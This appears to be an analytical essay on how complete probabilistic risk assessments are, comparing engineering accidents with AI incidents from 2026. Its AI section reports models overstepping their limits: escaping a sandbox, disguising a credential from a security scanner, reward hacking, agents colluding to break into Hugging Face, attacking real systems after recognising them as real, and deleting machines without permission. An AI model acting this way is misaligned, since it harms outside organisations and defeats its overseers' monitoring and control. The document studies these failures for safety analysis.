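Benjamin and colleagues conclude that in a complex system with little or no operating experience, UU risk is typically about four times the known risk, which gives a $K$ of 5. If a PRA of a new spacecraft gives a 1 in 500 chance of losing the crew, its managers should plan for about 1 in 100. The recommended $K$ ranges from 2, for familiar technology developed without much time pressure, to 10, for radically new technology developed in a great hurry by an organisation that puts cost and schedule first. $K$ falls to 1 after about 125 flights if the risk has clearly levelled off. The guidelines cite Delta as the basis for a $K$ of 2, although the analysis found almost no UU risk for Delta.

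### Putting unknown causes into the calculation

Two of the same researchers, Everett and Dezfuli, later proposed including the missing risk in the PRA itself. In *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2018), they add a branch called "unknown failure causes" at several levels of a fault tree. These branches are much like Kaplan and Garrick's "other" row, except that an analyst can assign different amounts of unknown risk to different parts of the system.

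The probability for the new branch comes from the record of similar systems. Rockets, for example, have rarely done better than one failure in 200 launches, so an analyst would have good reason to doubt a PRA that predicted one in 5,000. If the known causes have a 10% chance of destroying a rocket and experience with similar rockets suggests 30% in total, the unknown causes must have a probability of

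$$P_U = \frac{P_T - P_K}{1 - P_K} = \frac{0.30 - 0.10}{1 - 0.10} \approx 0.22$$

This is slightly more than the difference of 0.20 because known and unknown causes could both occur on the same flight. Everett and Dezfuli treat all these probabilities as uncertain and update them with Bayes' theorem. As a result, a string of successful flights makes a large unknown risk less likely, though it would hardly change an ordinary PRA.

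The calculation also needs a completeness factor, the fraction of the total risk that the PRA identified, which equals $1/K$. In their example, they assume it averages 30%. Because they assume this figure, the method provides no new evidence about how complete PRAs are, though it is a sensible way to use an estimate of completeness.

It may also put the missing risk in the wrong place. Everett and Dezfuli use the shuttle as their main illustration of unknown causes, but they had earlier joined Benjamin and colleagues in classing the two shuttle accidents as underappreciated. NASA already knew about both dangers, so a better PRA would have raised the probabilities on existing branches. A new branch for unknown causes would have corrected the total risk estimate without directing anyone to the joint.

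In *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, Williams, Ross and Nieberding blame the gap on human error. They reviewed 54 failures of rockets, spacecraft and other large systems and found that human mistakes caused far more of them than faulty hardware did. In 1999, for example, a Titan IV rocket left a military satellite in a useless orbit because somebody had typed a zero instead of a one in the exponent of a software constant. Staff who checked the software missed the mistake, and the tests used default values instead of the flight values. A PRA built from component failure rates has no obvious way to account for such mistakes.

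Williams and colleagues instead had experts score a programme on a dozen kinds of human cause, such as too little testing of the whole system, and converted the score into a probability of failure. For Titan IV rockets with the same type of upper stage, they got 4.46%, while the actual failure rate was 6.67%. That makes $K$ about 1.5 and the missing share 33%, the lowest of any comparison here except Delta's. But they scored the programme after it had ended, and some individual scores were far off even though the total was close. The actual rate also seems to come from very few flights, since one failure in 15 would give 6.67%. The 95% interval would then run from about 0.2% to 32%, so the close match is weak evidence that the method works.

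### Why these shares exceed those from accident collections

In Sowers's collection of structural failures, the necessary technology didn't exist in 12% of cases, and fewer than 10% of the Chemical Safety Board's incidents involved undocumented hazards. Both percentages are close to the strict share. $K$ gives much higher figures mainly because UU risk also includes failure modes that somebody had already described but the analysis omitted or rated too low.

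If a fraction $m$ of the UU risk comes from failure modes that were unknown or unlisted, the standard share of the risk is

$$m\left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

With a $K$ of 5, the standard share is 40% if $m$ is one half and 8% if $m$ is one tenth. For the shuttle, $m$ could be close to zero, because Benjamin and colleagues attribute most of its UU risk to the booster and the foam, and NASA had considered both. The shuttle's standard share could therefore be almost zero even though its missing share is 80%. A coder who required the earlier analyses to include the full path from the leaking joint to the External Tank would get a much higher $m$.

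The systems also differed in how new they were. The shuttle and most of the rockets were new when the gap was largest. Sowers and the Chemical Safety Board mostly dealt with kinds of buildings, foundations and chemical processes that engineers had used for decades, and whose failures were already covered in building codes and textbooks. Downer's theory would also predict a larger gap in new technology.

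The choice of systems probably also inflates $K$. In a 2014 version of their paper, Benjamin and colleagues say that they looked at programmes with a history of catastrophic accidents or near misses. If many programmes each had a perfect PRA that predicted an average of 0.5 accidents, about 39% of them would still have at least one accident, and those programmes would average 1.27. A researcher who studied only that group would calculate a $K$ of about 2.5 and conclude that the PRAs had missed 61% of the risk, when they had missed none. This bias matters most for the shuttle and for reactors, which have had few accidents, and less for Soyuz or Atlas, which failed dozens of times.

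Good controls raise the missing share in both kinds of evidence, for the same reason as in the example of 100 failure modes. If engineers halve the known risk and leave the UU risk unchanged, a $K$ of 5 becomes 9 and the missing share rises from 80% to 89%, even though the system is safer. Benjamin and colleagues think this happens less than one might expect, because measures against a known danger often help against others. After Columbia, for example, NASA began photographing the shuttle's surface in orbit to look for damage from foam, and the photographs could also reveal damage from micrometeoroids.

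## AI incidents and the risk documents that preceded them

Modern AI models are learned systems, whose behaviour comes mainly from training on data rather than from rules that designers wrote. Nobody seems to have published a study comparing AI incidents with earlier risk documents. But several incidents from 2026 have enough dated documents to classify, roughly, whether the failure mode had been identified beforehand.

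### What stands in for a hazard analysis

AI companies publish three main kinds of document about what could go wrong with their models. A frontier safety framework is a standing policy that names dangerous capabilities and sets out what the company must do once a model has them. A system card describes a particular model's test results and safeguards. A risk report assesses the danger from a company's models more broadly. Developers of self-driving cars write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a vehicle is safe enough for a particular use.

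OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), dated 26 June, quotes the company's framework, whose highest level of danger in cybersecurity, "Critical", includes a model that could plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. This definition specifies what a model can do but not who would start the attack, what would go wrong first or which safeguard would have to fail, so it is closer to one of aviation's severity classes than to a row in an FMEA.

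The system card's threat model prioritizes three kinds of cyberattack: an intrusion into industrial control systems, a flaw that lets malicious code spread by itself through widely used software, and a multi-billion-dollar intrusion into international banking. These entries point to controls such as blocking harmful answers and vetting users. But the attackers OpenAI envisioned were nation states, terrorists and criminals who might misuse the model.

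The card treats misbehaviour by the model separately. OpenAI had the new model continue earlier coding sessions by its own staff and graded its actions from 0 to 4. Grade 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling monitoring systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model in the family, took such actions more often than its predecessor, although OpenAI judged the rates still low. In one real session, a user told it to delete three virtual machines. When it couldn't find them, it ran a destructive clean-up on three others without asking. Such examples are about as concrete as a HAZOP entry, and they suggest controls such as requiring permission or supervising the model's work.

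OpenAI also searched simulated ChatGPT conversations for kinds of misbehaviour it had not listed, and found none. It made the simulations by taking real conversations with an older model and replacing the last reply, so the search could reveal only failures that arise in ordinary conversations. Like a repeat HAZOP, it could find nothing even if failures remained, because they might be of a kind the method couldn't detect.

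### A long-running model at OpenAI

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes problems with a model trained to work on its own for long periods. In one test, staff told the model to post its results only to an internal messaging service, but the test's public rules also asked for a post on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox (the sealed-off environment in which it ran) and posted to GitHub. Earlier models had given up at that point. In another case, the model disguised a login credential so that a security scanner wouldn't recognise it, and openly explained that this was the purpose. OpenAI paused access to the model.

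OpenAI called these "novel failures not captured in our existing pre-deployment evaluations". A company can know about a danger without testing for it, so this description alone doesn't justify the code "unknown". OpenAI had built the sandbox to block outside access, so it had presumably considered that a model might try to get out and had expected the sandbox to hold. The best code is "underrated" for the broad category, in which a model gets round its restrictions to finish a task, and "unlisted" for the particular chain of events, in which a persistent model follows the wrong one of two conflicting instructions. The June system card can't serve as the earlier document, because these failures probably happened before OpenAI published it.

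OpenAI drew much the same lesson as the critics of the Reactor Safety Study, writing that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". It added a general defence, like a blast wall: a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. OpenAI replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, and the new safeguards missed only minor misconduct. But the same kinds of failure had prompted the safeguards, so the result is weak evidence that they would catch new kinds.

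### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a platform where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own with software tools) broke into its systems while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. GPT-5.6 Sol took part, but an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the activity.

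*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. On 8 July, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Many had been given impossible tasks, so they looked for ways to fool the program that scored the test. About 700 agents joined the attack, which they realised was out of bounds, mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

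OpenAI gives a different motive, which is finding the solutions online. Acting on either motive is a form of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. OpenAI calls this a long-standing problem and cites its own work on it from a decade earlier, so nobody could reasonably code the broad category as "unknown". The table compares each step with the June system card and with signs that OpenAI later found in its records.

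| Step in the incident | Closest entry in the card of 26 June | Earlier sign at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Agents receive impossible tasks | Impossible coding tasks, set deliberately to test honesty | 8 May: an agent in training gets an impossible task by mistake |
| They try to cheat | METR's finding of an unusually high rate of cheating | Research from a decade earlier |
| They get past restrictions | "Circumventing important security restrictions", at low rates | 26 May: agents gain internet access |
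| Isolated agents work together | No close equivalent | 12 and 13 May: agents leave notes for one another |
| They attack another company | Attacks by people who misuse a model | 13 May: an agent uses somebody else's Hugging Face credential |

The card also reported that, in tests, GPT-5.6 Sol could not carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets by itself. After the intrusion, OpenAI concluded that autonomous agents working together could successfully attack such targets. OpenAI had therefore considered the broad danger but underestimated what the models could do as a group, which supports the code "underrated". Another model did most of the work in the intrusion, so this is not quite a failed prediction about GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the other model as comparable in scale, so the card is a reasonable stand-in for an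 analysis of it.

The best code for the particular chain is "unlisted". The card says that its tests might understate what a model can do and gives "novel interactions" as one possible reason, but that is a catch-all like Kaplan and Garrick's "other" row, so it doesn't count as an entry. The entry on circumventing restrictions is more useful because it points to supervision, but it dealt with agents working for a user, whom OpenAI advised to supervise them. No user is watching in a test with tens of thousands of agents, so the accident fell outside the scope of the analysis, much as an accident during shutdown falls outside a PRA for full-power operation.

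The code changes if internal incident records count as hazard analysis. On 26 June, the date of the card, agents in another cyber test compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. An alert the next day led staff to the test, and they found that the agents were exchanging messages, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the test. The compromised service broke down on 4 July. OpenAI then learned how serious the compromise was, made some repairs and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response hadn't understood the significance of the agents' messages.

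With those records included, "underrated" is the best code for the chain as well. The code for Three Mile Island changed in the same way once engineers' memos were included. "Accepted" would fit only if the people who restarted the tests had understood that agents might band together again. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the full version of the June document, came out on 9 July, the day after the agents began organising, so it is too late to count.

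OpenAI attributes the intrusion to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages that misled other agents. These three conditions were not independent, although the description resembles one of Perrow's normal accidents. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Agents that had longer to work were also more likely to join the board. An impossible task therefore made the other two conditions more likely. Agents had also shown similar behaviour in May and June.

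Hindsight could make those earlier signs look clearer than they were. A coder would need to know how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless to judge how much the alert of 27 June should have worried anyone. OpenAI writes that some early signals could have led to a faster response "with the benefit of hindsight". Axios is harsher, reporting in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them.

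Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed the full sequence. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company asked the outside researchers to look only at 7 to 13 July, and Wijk and colleagues did not examine the earlier incidents in training. Most of the evidence for changing the code from "unlisted" to "underrated" therefore comes from OpenAI. These disclosures make the company look worse, so they are more credible than its claim that the combination was rare.

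One of the investigators later wrote a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Her surprise is some evidence that experts didn't expect this incident when it happened. It doesn't support coding the incident as "unknown", because an expert can be surprised by the timing or scale of something people had already described.

### Breaches by Anthropic's models

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to check its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Across six of them, Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations. In the tests, a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told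 the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding with the outside firm that provided the test environment.

The six runs involved three models:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. It recognised in every run that the system was real, but never stopped for that reason.
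- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. It had reasoned that doing so would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the machines was 2026.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then worked out that the target was real and stopped.

The closest thing to an earlier risk document is the instruction that told the models they had no internet access. It is hardly a hazard analysis, but it shows that Anthropic had considered internet access and believed that the tests excluded it. This supports coding the broad category, "a model under test attacks a real system", as "underrated". Anthropic's later comment that a test with only fictional targets "may appear to be low-risk" fits the same code, although the company wrote it after the breaches.

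Under the control-based rule, most details of each chain of events do not matter. An entry reading "the test machine is online by mistake" would have pointed to a check of the connection before each test, which would have stopped all three incidents. Neither company knew about the misconfiguration, so it is unlikely that either had written such an entry and acted on it. "Unlisted" is therefore the best provisional code. It would change to "underrated" or "accepted" if a risk assessment written before April, when the earliest breaches happened, named an accidental connection as a danger.

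### Model behaviour and ordinary faults

The Anthropic incidents began when somebody left a connection open, an ordinary fault that an FMEA of the test environment could have included without considering AI. Anthropic argues that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment (how well their behaviour matches what people want). But the open connection would have done no damage if the program on the machine had been harmless, and Opus 4.7 kept attacking after identifying the target as real. A complete analysis would have needed entries for both the open connection and a model that continues attacking real targets.

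Anthropic also observes that the newest model was the only one to stop without prompting, but rightly cautions against reading much into this. Even if a model's age made no difference, the only one to stop would have a one in three chance of being the newest.

In the Hugging Face case, the models' behaviour played a larger part because the agents had to defeat existing controls. They persisted, cheated and recruited one another, and OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded such behaviour. Ordinary faults also contributed. The test contained tasks that no model could solve, supporting software had security flaws, and OpenAI hadn't extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to this kind of research work.

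OpenAI's later experiments suggest that the test conditions mattered a great deal. When it ran the models with the instructions and software that customers get, their tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. It also calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI produced both results itself after the event, when it knew what behaviour to look for, so they probably overstate how well the same measures would work against a failure nobody has seen yet.

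An incident database's description of a cause can determine which earlier entry a coder looks for. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) attributes the breaches to misconfigured test environments. It is an automatically generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor and does not represent the OECD's official view. A coder who started from that description would search for entries about network settings and might overlook an entry about models that ignore signs of a real target. The 1986 account of Chernobyl could have misled coders in the same way.

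### Why these incidents give no rate

| Incident | Broad category | Particular chain | What would change the code for the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model | Underrated | Unlisted | An earlier entry for models that persist in getting round a sandbox |
| Hugging Face intrusion | Underrated | Unlisted | Underrated if incident records from May and June count |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Underrated | Unlisted | An earlier entry for a test machine that is online by mistake |
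| Claude Mythos 5 | Underrated | Unlisted | The same |
| Anthropic's research model | Underrated | Unlisted | The same |

Anthropic's three incidents came from one misconfiguration, so they should count as one accident, like the three damaged cores at Fukushima. That leaves three accidents. The share whose failure mode was missing from the earlier analysis is 0 out of 3 if a broad entry is enough and 3 out of 3 if the analysis has to contain the specific chain of events. The 95% intervals are 0% to 71% and 29% to 100%, and even these are too narrow, because two of the accidents happened at the same company and all three occurred within a few months. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler makes a similar point in *What Anthropic’s July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, writing that the two companies' July disclosures "do not establish an industry pattern".

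The incidents are also limited to those that somebody found and published. Anthropic's earliest breaches went unnoticed for about three months, until OpenAI's announcement prompted the company to search its records. Neither of the two affected organisations it managed to reach had detected anything. Other companies may have had similar incidents without searching for them. Surprising behaviour may also get more publicity than familiar faults, which would raise the share of unforeseen incidents among those published.

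Anthropic's review is unusual in reporting the total number of runs as well as the number of incidents. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about 1 in 47,000, with a 95% interval of roughly 1 in 16,000 to 1 in 228,000. But this is the rate of breaches in one company's tests, under conditions that may never recur. Calculating the share of AI accidents that come from missing failure modes would require a count of all accidents in systems that had a relevant risk document.

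Official investigations could eventually supply better cases, but no government investigator seems to have published findings on the causes of these incidents by early October 2026. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to establish which safeguards were active and whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour. Researchers with that access could also collect the risk documents that existed before the incidents, a kind of record the NTSB lacked when it reviewed aircraft certification.

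These incidents exposed data and credentials, but none was a catastrophe, and nobody was hurt in the published accounts. As with the hospital tests, results for minor incidents may not carry over to disasters. OpenAI's most detailed threat scenarios involved a human attacker, so its documents could be weakest on severe accidents that a model starts by itself.

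## Whether the base rate carries over to learned AI systems

A base rate is how often something happened in a group of past cases, which people use as a starting estimate for the next case. Suppose 30 of 100 engineering accidents (an invented figure) came from failure modes missing from the hazard analysis. Someone who knew nothing about the next engineering accident could reasonably start with a 30% chance that its failure mode was missing too. Only three recent accidents involving learned AI systems have enough published documents to classify even roughly, which makes it tempting to use the engineering base rate for these systems as well.

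The base rate carries over to learned AI systems only if they fail in broadly the same ways as other engineered systems. Their hazard lists would also have to be about as complete, and companies would have to act on them about as well, because good controls prevent accidents from listed failure modes and so raise the share that come from unlisted ones. The people classifying accidents would also have to define "missing" the same way for both kinds of system. If they required a specific entry for a pinhole in a rupture disk but accepted "cyberattack" as an entry for an AI accident, the two rates would not be comparable.

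*The Competence Shadow* (2026), a paper on engineers who use AI to help with safety work, points out that two FMEA tables can look identical even though people thought hard about one and merely accepted an AI's suggestions for the other. If AI companies draft their hazard lists by accepting an AI's suggestions, a long and tidy list will be poor evidence that the list is complete.

### How learned systems differ from engineered ones

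The table compares a typical engineered system, such as a chemical plant, with a general-purpose AI model.

| Feature | Engineered system | General-purpose AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Written specification | Describes what each part should do and within what limits | Describes intended behaviour, but not everything the model can do |
| Separable parts | Engineers can test valves and pumps one at a time | Most behaviour comes from one network with no clear division into parts |
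| Settled theory | Physics and chemistry explain most failures | No theory reliably predicts behaviour in new situations |
| Years of operation | Often decades with similar designs | Often months before a new model replaces it |
| Adversaries | Uncommon, and accident counts often exclude them | Common, and central to companies' risk documents |
| Pace of change | Engineers can review most modifications one by one | Retraining can change many behaviours at once |

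A hazard analysis normally starts from what the system is for and where it will operate. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) describes the goal as identifying risk within a defined operating envelope, and adds that hazard analysis should not be the only technique. Engineering accidents may be a fair guide to a driverless taxi that stays on certain streets, because it has such an envelope, but they are a worse guide to a model that people use for medical questions, programming and hacking tests.

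Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, explain that early translation programs worked in steps, such as labelling parts of speech and then looking up words. Developers checked each step, which stopped errors from spreading. Now a single network does the whole translation, without those checkpoints. A HAZOP team could have examined the old programs step by step, but can't do this with a single network.

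The difference is smaller for the system around the model. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) points out that companies surround a model with filters, monitors, human reviewers and emergency procedures. Engineers can draw these as control loops without understanding how the model works internally, and an accident that starts in one of them may resemble an ordinary engineering accident.

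The lack of a settled theory makes accidents harder to classify as well as to predict. Duckenfield could explain all 32 of the Irish structural failures he studied with existing theory. If nobody can explain why a model misbehaved, the person classifying the accident has no failure mode to look for in the earlier documents. The 1991 Boeing 737 crash at Colorado Springs posed the same problem for ten years.

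Heavy use may make up for the short lives of learned systems, since operating experience with a popular model can build up quickly. But people have to recognise trouble to learn from it, and Maas (2018), in *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’*, warns that operators may not know what a near-accident in an AI system looks like. The records also have gaps. Some of the 22 experts at a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) worried that developers publicise successes and not failures. Incident reports often lack detail about what the AI did, and it can be hard to separate its contribution from a person's.

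Unlike corrosion, attackers look for weaknesses that nobody has dealt with, so they probably raise the share of disasters that come from failure modes missing from earlier hazard analyses. The NTSB left the attacks of 11 September out of its count of airline accidents, so a base rate from that count would be weak evidence about deliberate attacks on AI systems.

### The case for a higher share

Engineers design a relief valve to do a particular job. The developers of a learned system choose its training data and how to score its answers, and then find out much of what it does by testing it. They can't easily list the failure modes of an ability they don't know the system has.

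Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, add that an AI system can itself discover and exploit unknown failure modes, for example by satisfying its objective in a way its designers didn't anticipate. They compare such a system to a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running. Jackson and colleagues likewise argue that probabilistic risk assessment is a poor fit for these systems without major changes, because it assumes analysts can identify most failure modes in advance. Wisakanto worked on both papers, so they are not independent.

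*Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that in fields such as medicine, people often know the set of things that could go wrong, but that nobody can conceive of all the relevant events for the most advanced AI.

That probably gives the older fields too much credit. Two hospital teams analysed the use of two familiar antibiotics, and neither listed omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure. Even if analysts can't imagine every AI failure, most accidents may still come from failures they can imagine. The engineering record looks much like that, with hardly any well-documented disasters coded as unknown.

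Other arguments for a higher share come from Perrow's theory of normal accidents. Maas thinks many uses of AI may be even more prone to such accidents than nuclear power or aviation. AI systems are opaque and can act faster than people can intervene, their operators have goals besides safety, and competition encourages them to cut corners. Safety features can make accidents more likely by adding more interacting parts. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) also predicts more normal accidents as AI takes on a larger role, because operators will understand the whole system less well.

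Maas allows for exceptions. A biased program that advises judges on prison sentences can do serious harm, but people have time to check its advice before acting on it. In healthcare and transport, everyone involved has an interest in safety and a reason to share lessons. He expects the worst problems in warfare and cyberspace, where people have no time to check and no shared interest in safety.

Bianchi and colleagues were more cautious about the AI systems of their time, which they called complex but not yet tightly coupled, because few systems connected one model to another. They expected coupling to increase, and suggested reducing it with measures as simple as a screen that asks the user to confirm an action. They also added two features to Perrow's theory. AI is easily available, so a failure could begin almost anywhere, and it is incomplete, in that it works only up to a certain level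 of accuracy and may do badly in unfamiliar conditions. They wrote that AI systems could not yet take on tasks they were not designed for. That was reasonable at the time, but the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face suggests that it is out of date.

Neither paper counts accidents, and both draw some support from disasters that Perrow excluded from his theory. Maas includes Challenger among the accidents the theory helps to explain, and Bianchi and colleagues write that Chernobyl unfolded much as Perrow had described. According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Perrow blamed both disasters on serious management failures. If AI accidents resemble those two, poor management of known dangers may matter more than unexpected combinations of failures.

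A related argument is that if an accident happened, nobody had foreseen it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies lessons from past disasters to AI, cites Perrow for the idea that designers who had foreseen a failure would probably have redesigned the system to prevent it. NASA's waiver for Challenger's booster joint is a counterexample, because NASA knew the joint could fail and kept flying. AI companies under commercial pressure could also foresee a failure and carry on.

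Unlike Perrow, Dietterich (2018) argues in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* that where errors could be catastrophic, the people and the AI together must work as a high-reliability organisation, like the crew of an aircraft carrier. This could greatly reduce the number of accidents, though the share caused by unlisted failure modes might rise.

### The case for a lower share

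Researchers described many of the ways AI could fail, such as reward hacking, before those failures did much harm. In 2018 Maas pointed to an existing research programme on unwanted side effects. In 2025 Wisakanto and colleagues used systems that exploit their reward functions to illustrate a "known known", a risk that people are aware of and understand. They also listed harmful coordination between AI systems and safety measures that work in testing but fail in use. These entries predate the July 2026 intrusion by more than a year, which is further evidence against coding it as "unknown".

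This is good evidence that the strict share is low, but it is little evidence about the standard share, which depends on the system's own hazard analysis. The Chemical Safety Board's count of incidents with documented hazards had the same limitation.

Public lists of AI risks are also so broad that almost any accident would match an entry. Jackson and colleagues describe the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of potential and observed AI risks, as large and diverse, with many overlapping entries. A coder could test such a list by inventing plausible accidents and checking how many it covers. If the list covers 95% of real accidents and 95% of invented ones, a match with a real accident is not evidence of foresight.

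Whether a hazard list covers a new form of reward hacking can depend on how detailed its entries are. Suppose a company trains a model to write programs that pass a set of tests. The entry "the model cheats" is too vague to suggest a particular control. "The model edits the tests" suggests locking the test files, but that won't stop a model that finds the expected answers and writes a program that prints them. "The model passes the tests without solving the problem" suggests a second set of tests that the model never sees, which would catch both tricks. Under the control-based rule, this last entry covers ways of cheating that nobody has thought of yet. Wisakanto and colleagues can therefore be right that AI systems fail in new ways, and a good hazard list can still cover those failures.

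The share of accidents from unlisted failure modes could also be low because companies control known dangers badly. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that measures against loss of control over AI were "vastly underdeveloped", and that companies typically described research they planned to do rather than safeguards that already worked. If known dangers are poorly controlled, they will cause most of the accidents until safeguards improve.

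### The case that the share is undefined

An accident can be counted as missing from a hazard list only if the list is specific enough to leave something out. Stelling and colleagues scored the published safety frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria, using practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power as a benchmark. The median score was 18%. Nine of the twelve companies monitored only two to four broad areas of risk, such as cyberattacks or loss of control, and most didn't explain why they left out others. Every company scored between 0% and 10% on finding new kinds of risk.

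Suppose a company's only relevant entry is "loss of control", and one of its models deletes a hospital's records without permission. One coder accepts the entry and calls the failure listed. Another applies the control-based rule and calls it unlisted, because the entry doesn't name a particular control. A third might say that a page of headings isn't a hazard analysis and call the accident unanalysed. If all the company's accidents were like this, the standard share would be 0% under the first reading, 100% under the second, and undefined (zero divided by zero) under the third.

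The definitions used so far narrow this down to 100%. The control-based rule excludes 0%, and most frameworks count as hazard analyses, though poor ones. The 100% share is well defined, but it mostly measures how vaguely companies write, so it isn't sensible to compare it with a share from chemical plants whose HAZOP records name individual valves.

Some AI companies' hazard entries are specific enough that a later accident could show them to be wrong. Meta's framework includes a scenario in which AI automatically breaks into a large company's network that has the latest security updates and requires more than a password to log in. An attack on a badly protected network would fall outside that entry. Cohere's framework explicitly rejects the risk of AI that acts autonomously or copies itself, on the grounds that studies of it are too immature. If a Cohere model caused such an accident, the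 best code would be "underrated", because the company recorded why it set the danger aside.

Stelling and colleagues also assessed only frameworks, not system cards, which can describe misbehaviour in more detail. They scored companies' commitments rather than their practices, and their assessment predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy. Nearly all of them work for SaferAI, and the criteria came from SaferAI's own risk management proposal. Their findings support the narrower claim that frameworks alone are too vague to give a useful share.

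### Attempts to write more specific lists

Safety engineers have been trying to fix this vagueness by applying their own methods to AI. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) drew seven lessons from Leveson's work and observed that people did not agree on how to diagnose and eliminate new AI hazards. He treats safety as a property of technology, people and institutions together. On that view, even an accurate list of a model's dangerous abilities would be incomplete. His later response to an international report on AI safety is titled *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025).

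Mylius applied STPA to a published scenario in which an AI company uses a model for internal research without fully trusting it. The danger was that the model might send confidential code outside the company. He started with a list of 18 hazards, picked one, and worked through the company's control loops to see how each command could be unsafe. He examined four unsafe commands in detail.

He found both human and technical causes. Staff might delay shutting the model down because of pressure to finish a project, a human reviewer might come to trust the model too much, and a safety function might fail without anyone noticing. An analyst can identify a control for each of these causes, such as giving security staff the authority to stop the work, but can't do so from "loss of control" alone.

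Mylius concluded that STPA can find causes that a less structured analysis may miss. He compared his results with an existing outline of a safety case for the same scenario. The outline was not meant to be exhaustive, so it was easy to improve on. He also acknowledges that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. Because he had no record of real incidents to check against, the exercise doesn't measure what share of the real causes STPA finds.

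A pilot study at Google comes a little closer. Mylius reports that two engineers spent five months, part-time, applying STPA to the reliability of one of the company's online services. They found defects that, if fixed beforehand, would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. But recall can't be calculated without the total number of incidents, and the study examined an online service rather than a learned model. John Thomas, one of the study's two writers, also helped develop STPA.

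Wisakanto and colleagues adapted probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) for AI systems. Assessors examine a system's abilities, its specialised knowledge, what its surroundings let it do and the parts of society it could affect. They trace paths from these to possible harms, working both forwards from the system and backwards from the harms. They then put the likelihood and severity of each harm into broad bands, because there is too little history to support exact probabilities.

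This produces a written list with reasons, which a later coder could compare with an accident. The bands are less useful for detecting missing risk. If each band covers a factor of ten, the fivefold shortfall that Benjamin and colleagues estimated for new systems could fit within a single band. Wisakanto and colleagues present a method and a workbook but don't test how many real incidents the method would have anticipated.

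Mylius suggests that breaking the analysis into small, well-defined tasks would let AI do more of it. That could make detailed lists practical for systems that change every few months. It could also produce the kind of table *The Competence Shadow* warns about, in which most of the failure modes come from an AI and people only edit the wording. A trial could compare an AI-assisted list with one people wrote independently, then check both against later incidents.

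### Giving engineering accidents partial weight

None of the three positions justifies ignoring the engineering record completely or applying it unchanged. A compromise is to count each engineering accident as a fraction of an AI accident. Start with a uniform prior, which treats every possible share from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Then suppose that 30 of 100 engineering accidents and 4 of 5 AI accidents came from unlisted failure modes. (Both counts are invented.) If each engineering accident has weight $w$, Bayes' theorem gives an average estimate for AI of

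$$\frac{1 + 30w + 4}{2 + 100w + 5}$$

The 1 and the 2 come from the uniform prior. With a weight of one tenth, the 100 engineering accidents count as 10, of which 3 are unlisted. The estimate is then 8/17, or 47%.

| Weight of each engineering accident | Estimated share for AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 24% to 42% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 23% to 48% |
| 0.1 | 47% | 25% to 70% |
| 0 | 71% | 36% to 96% |

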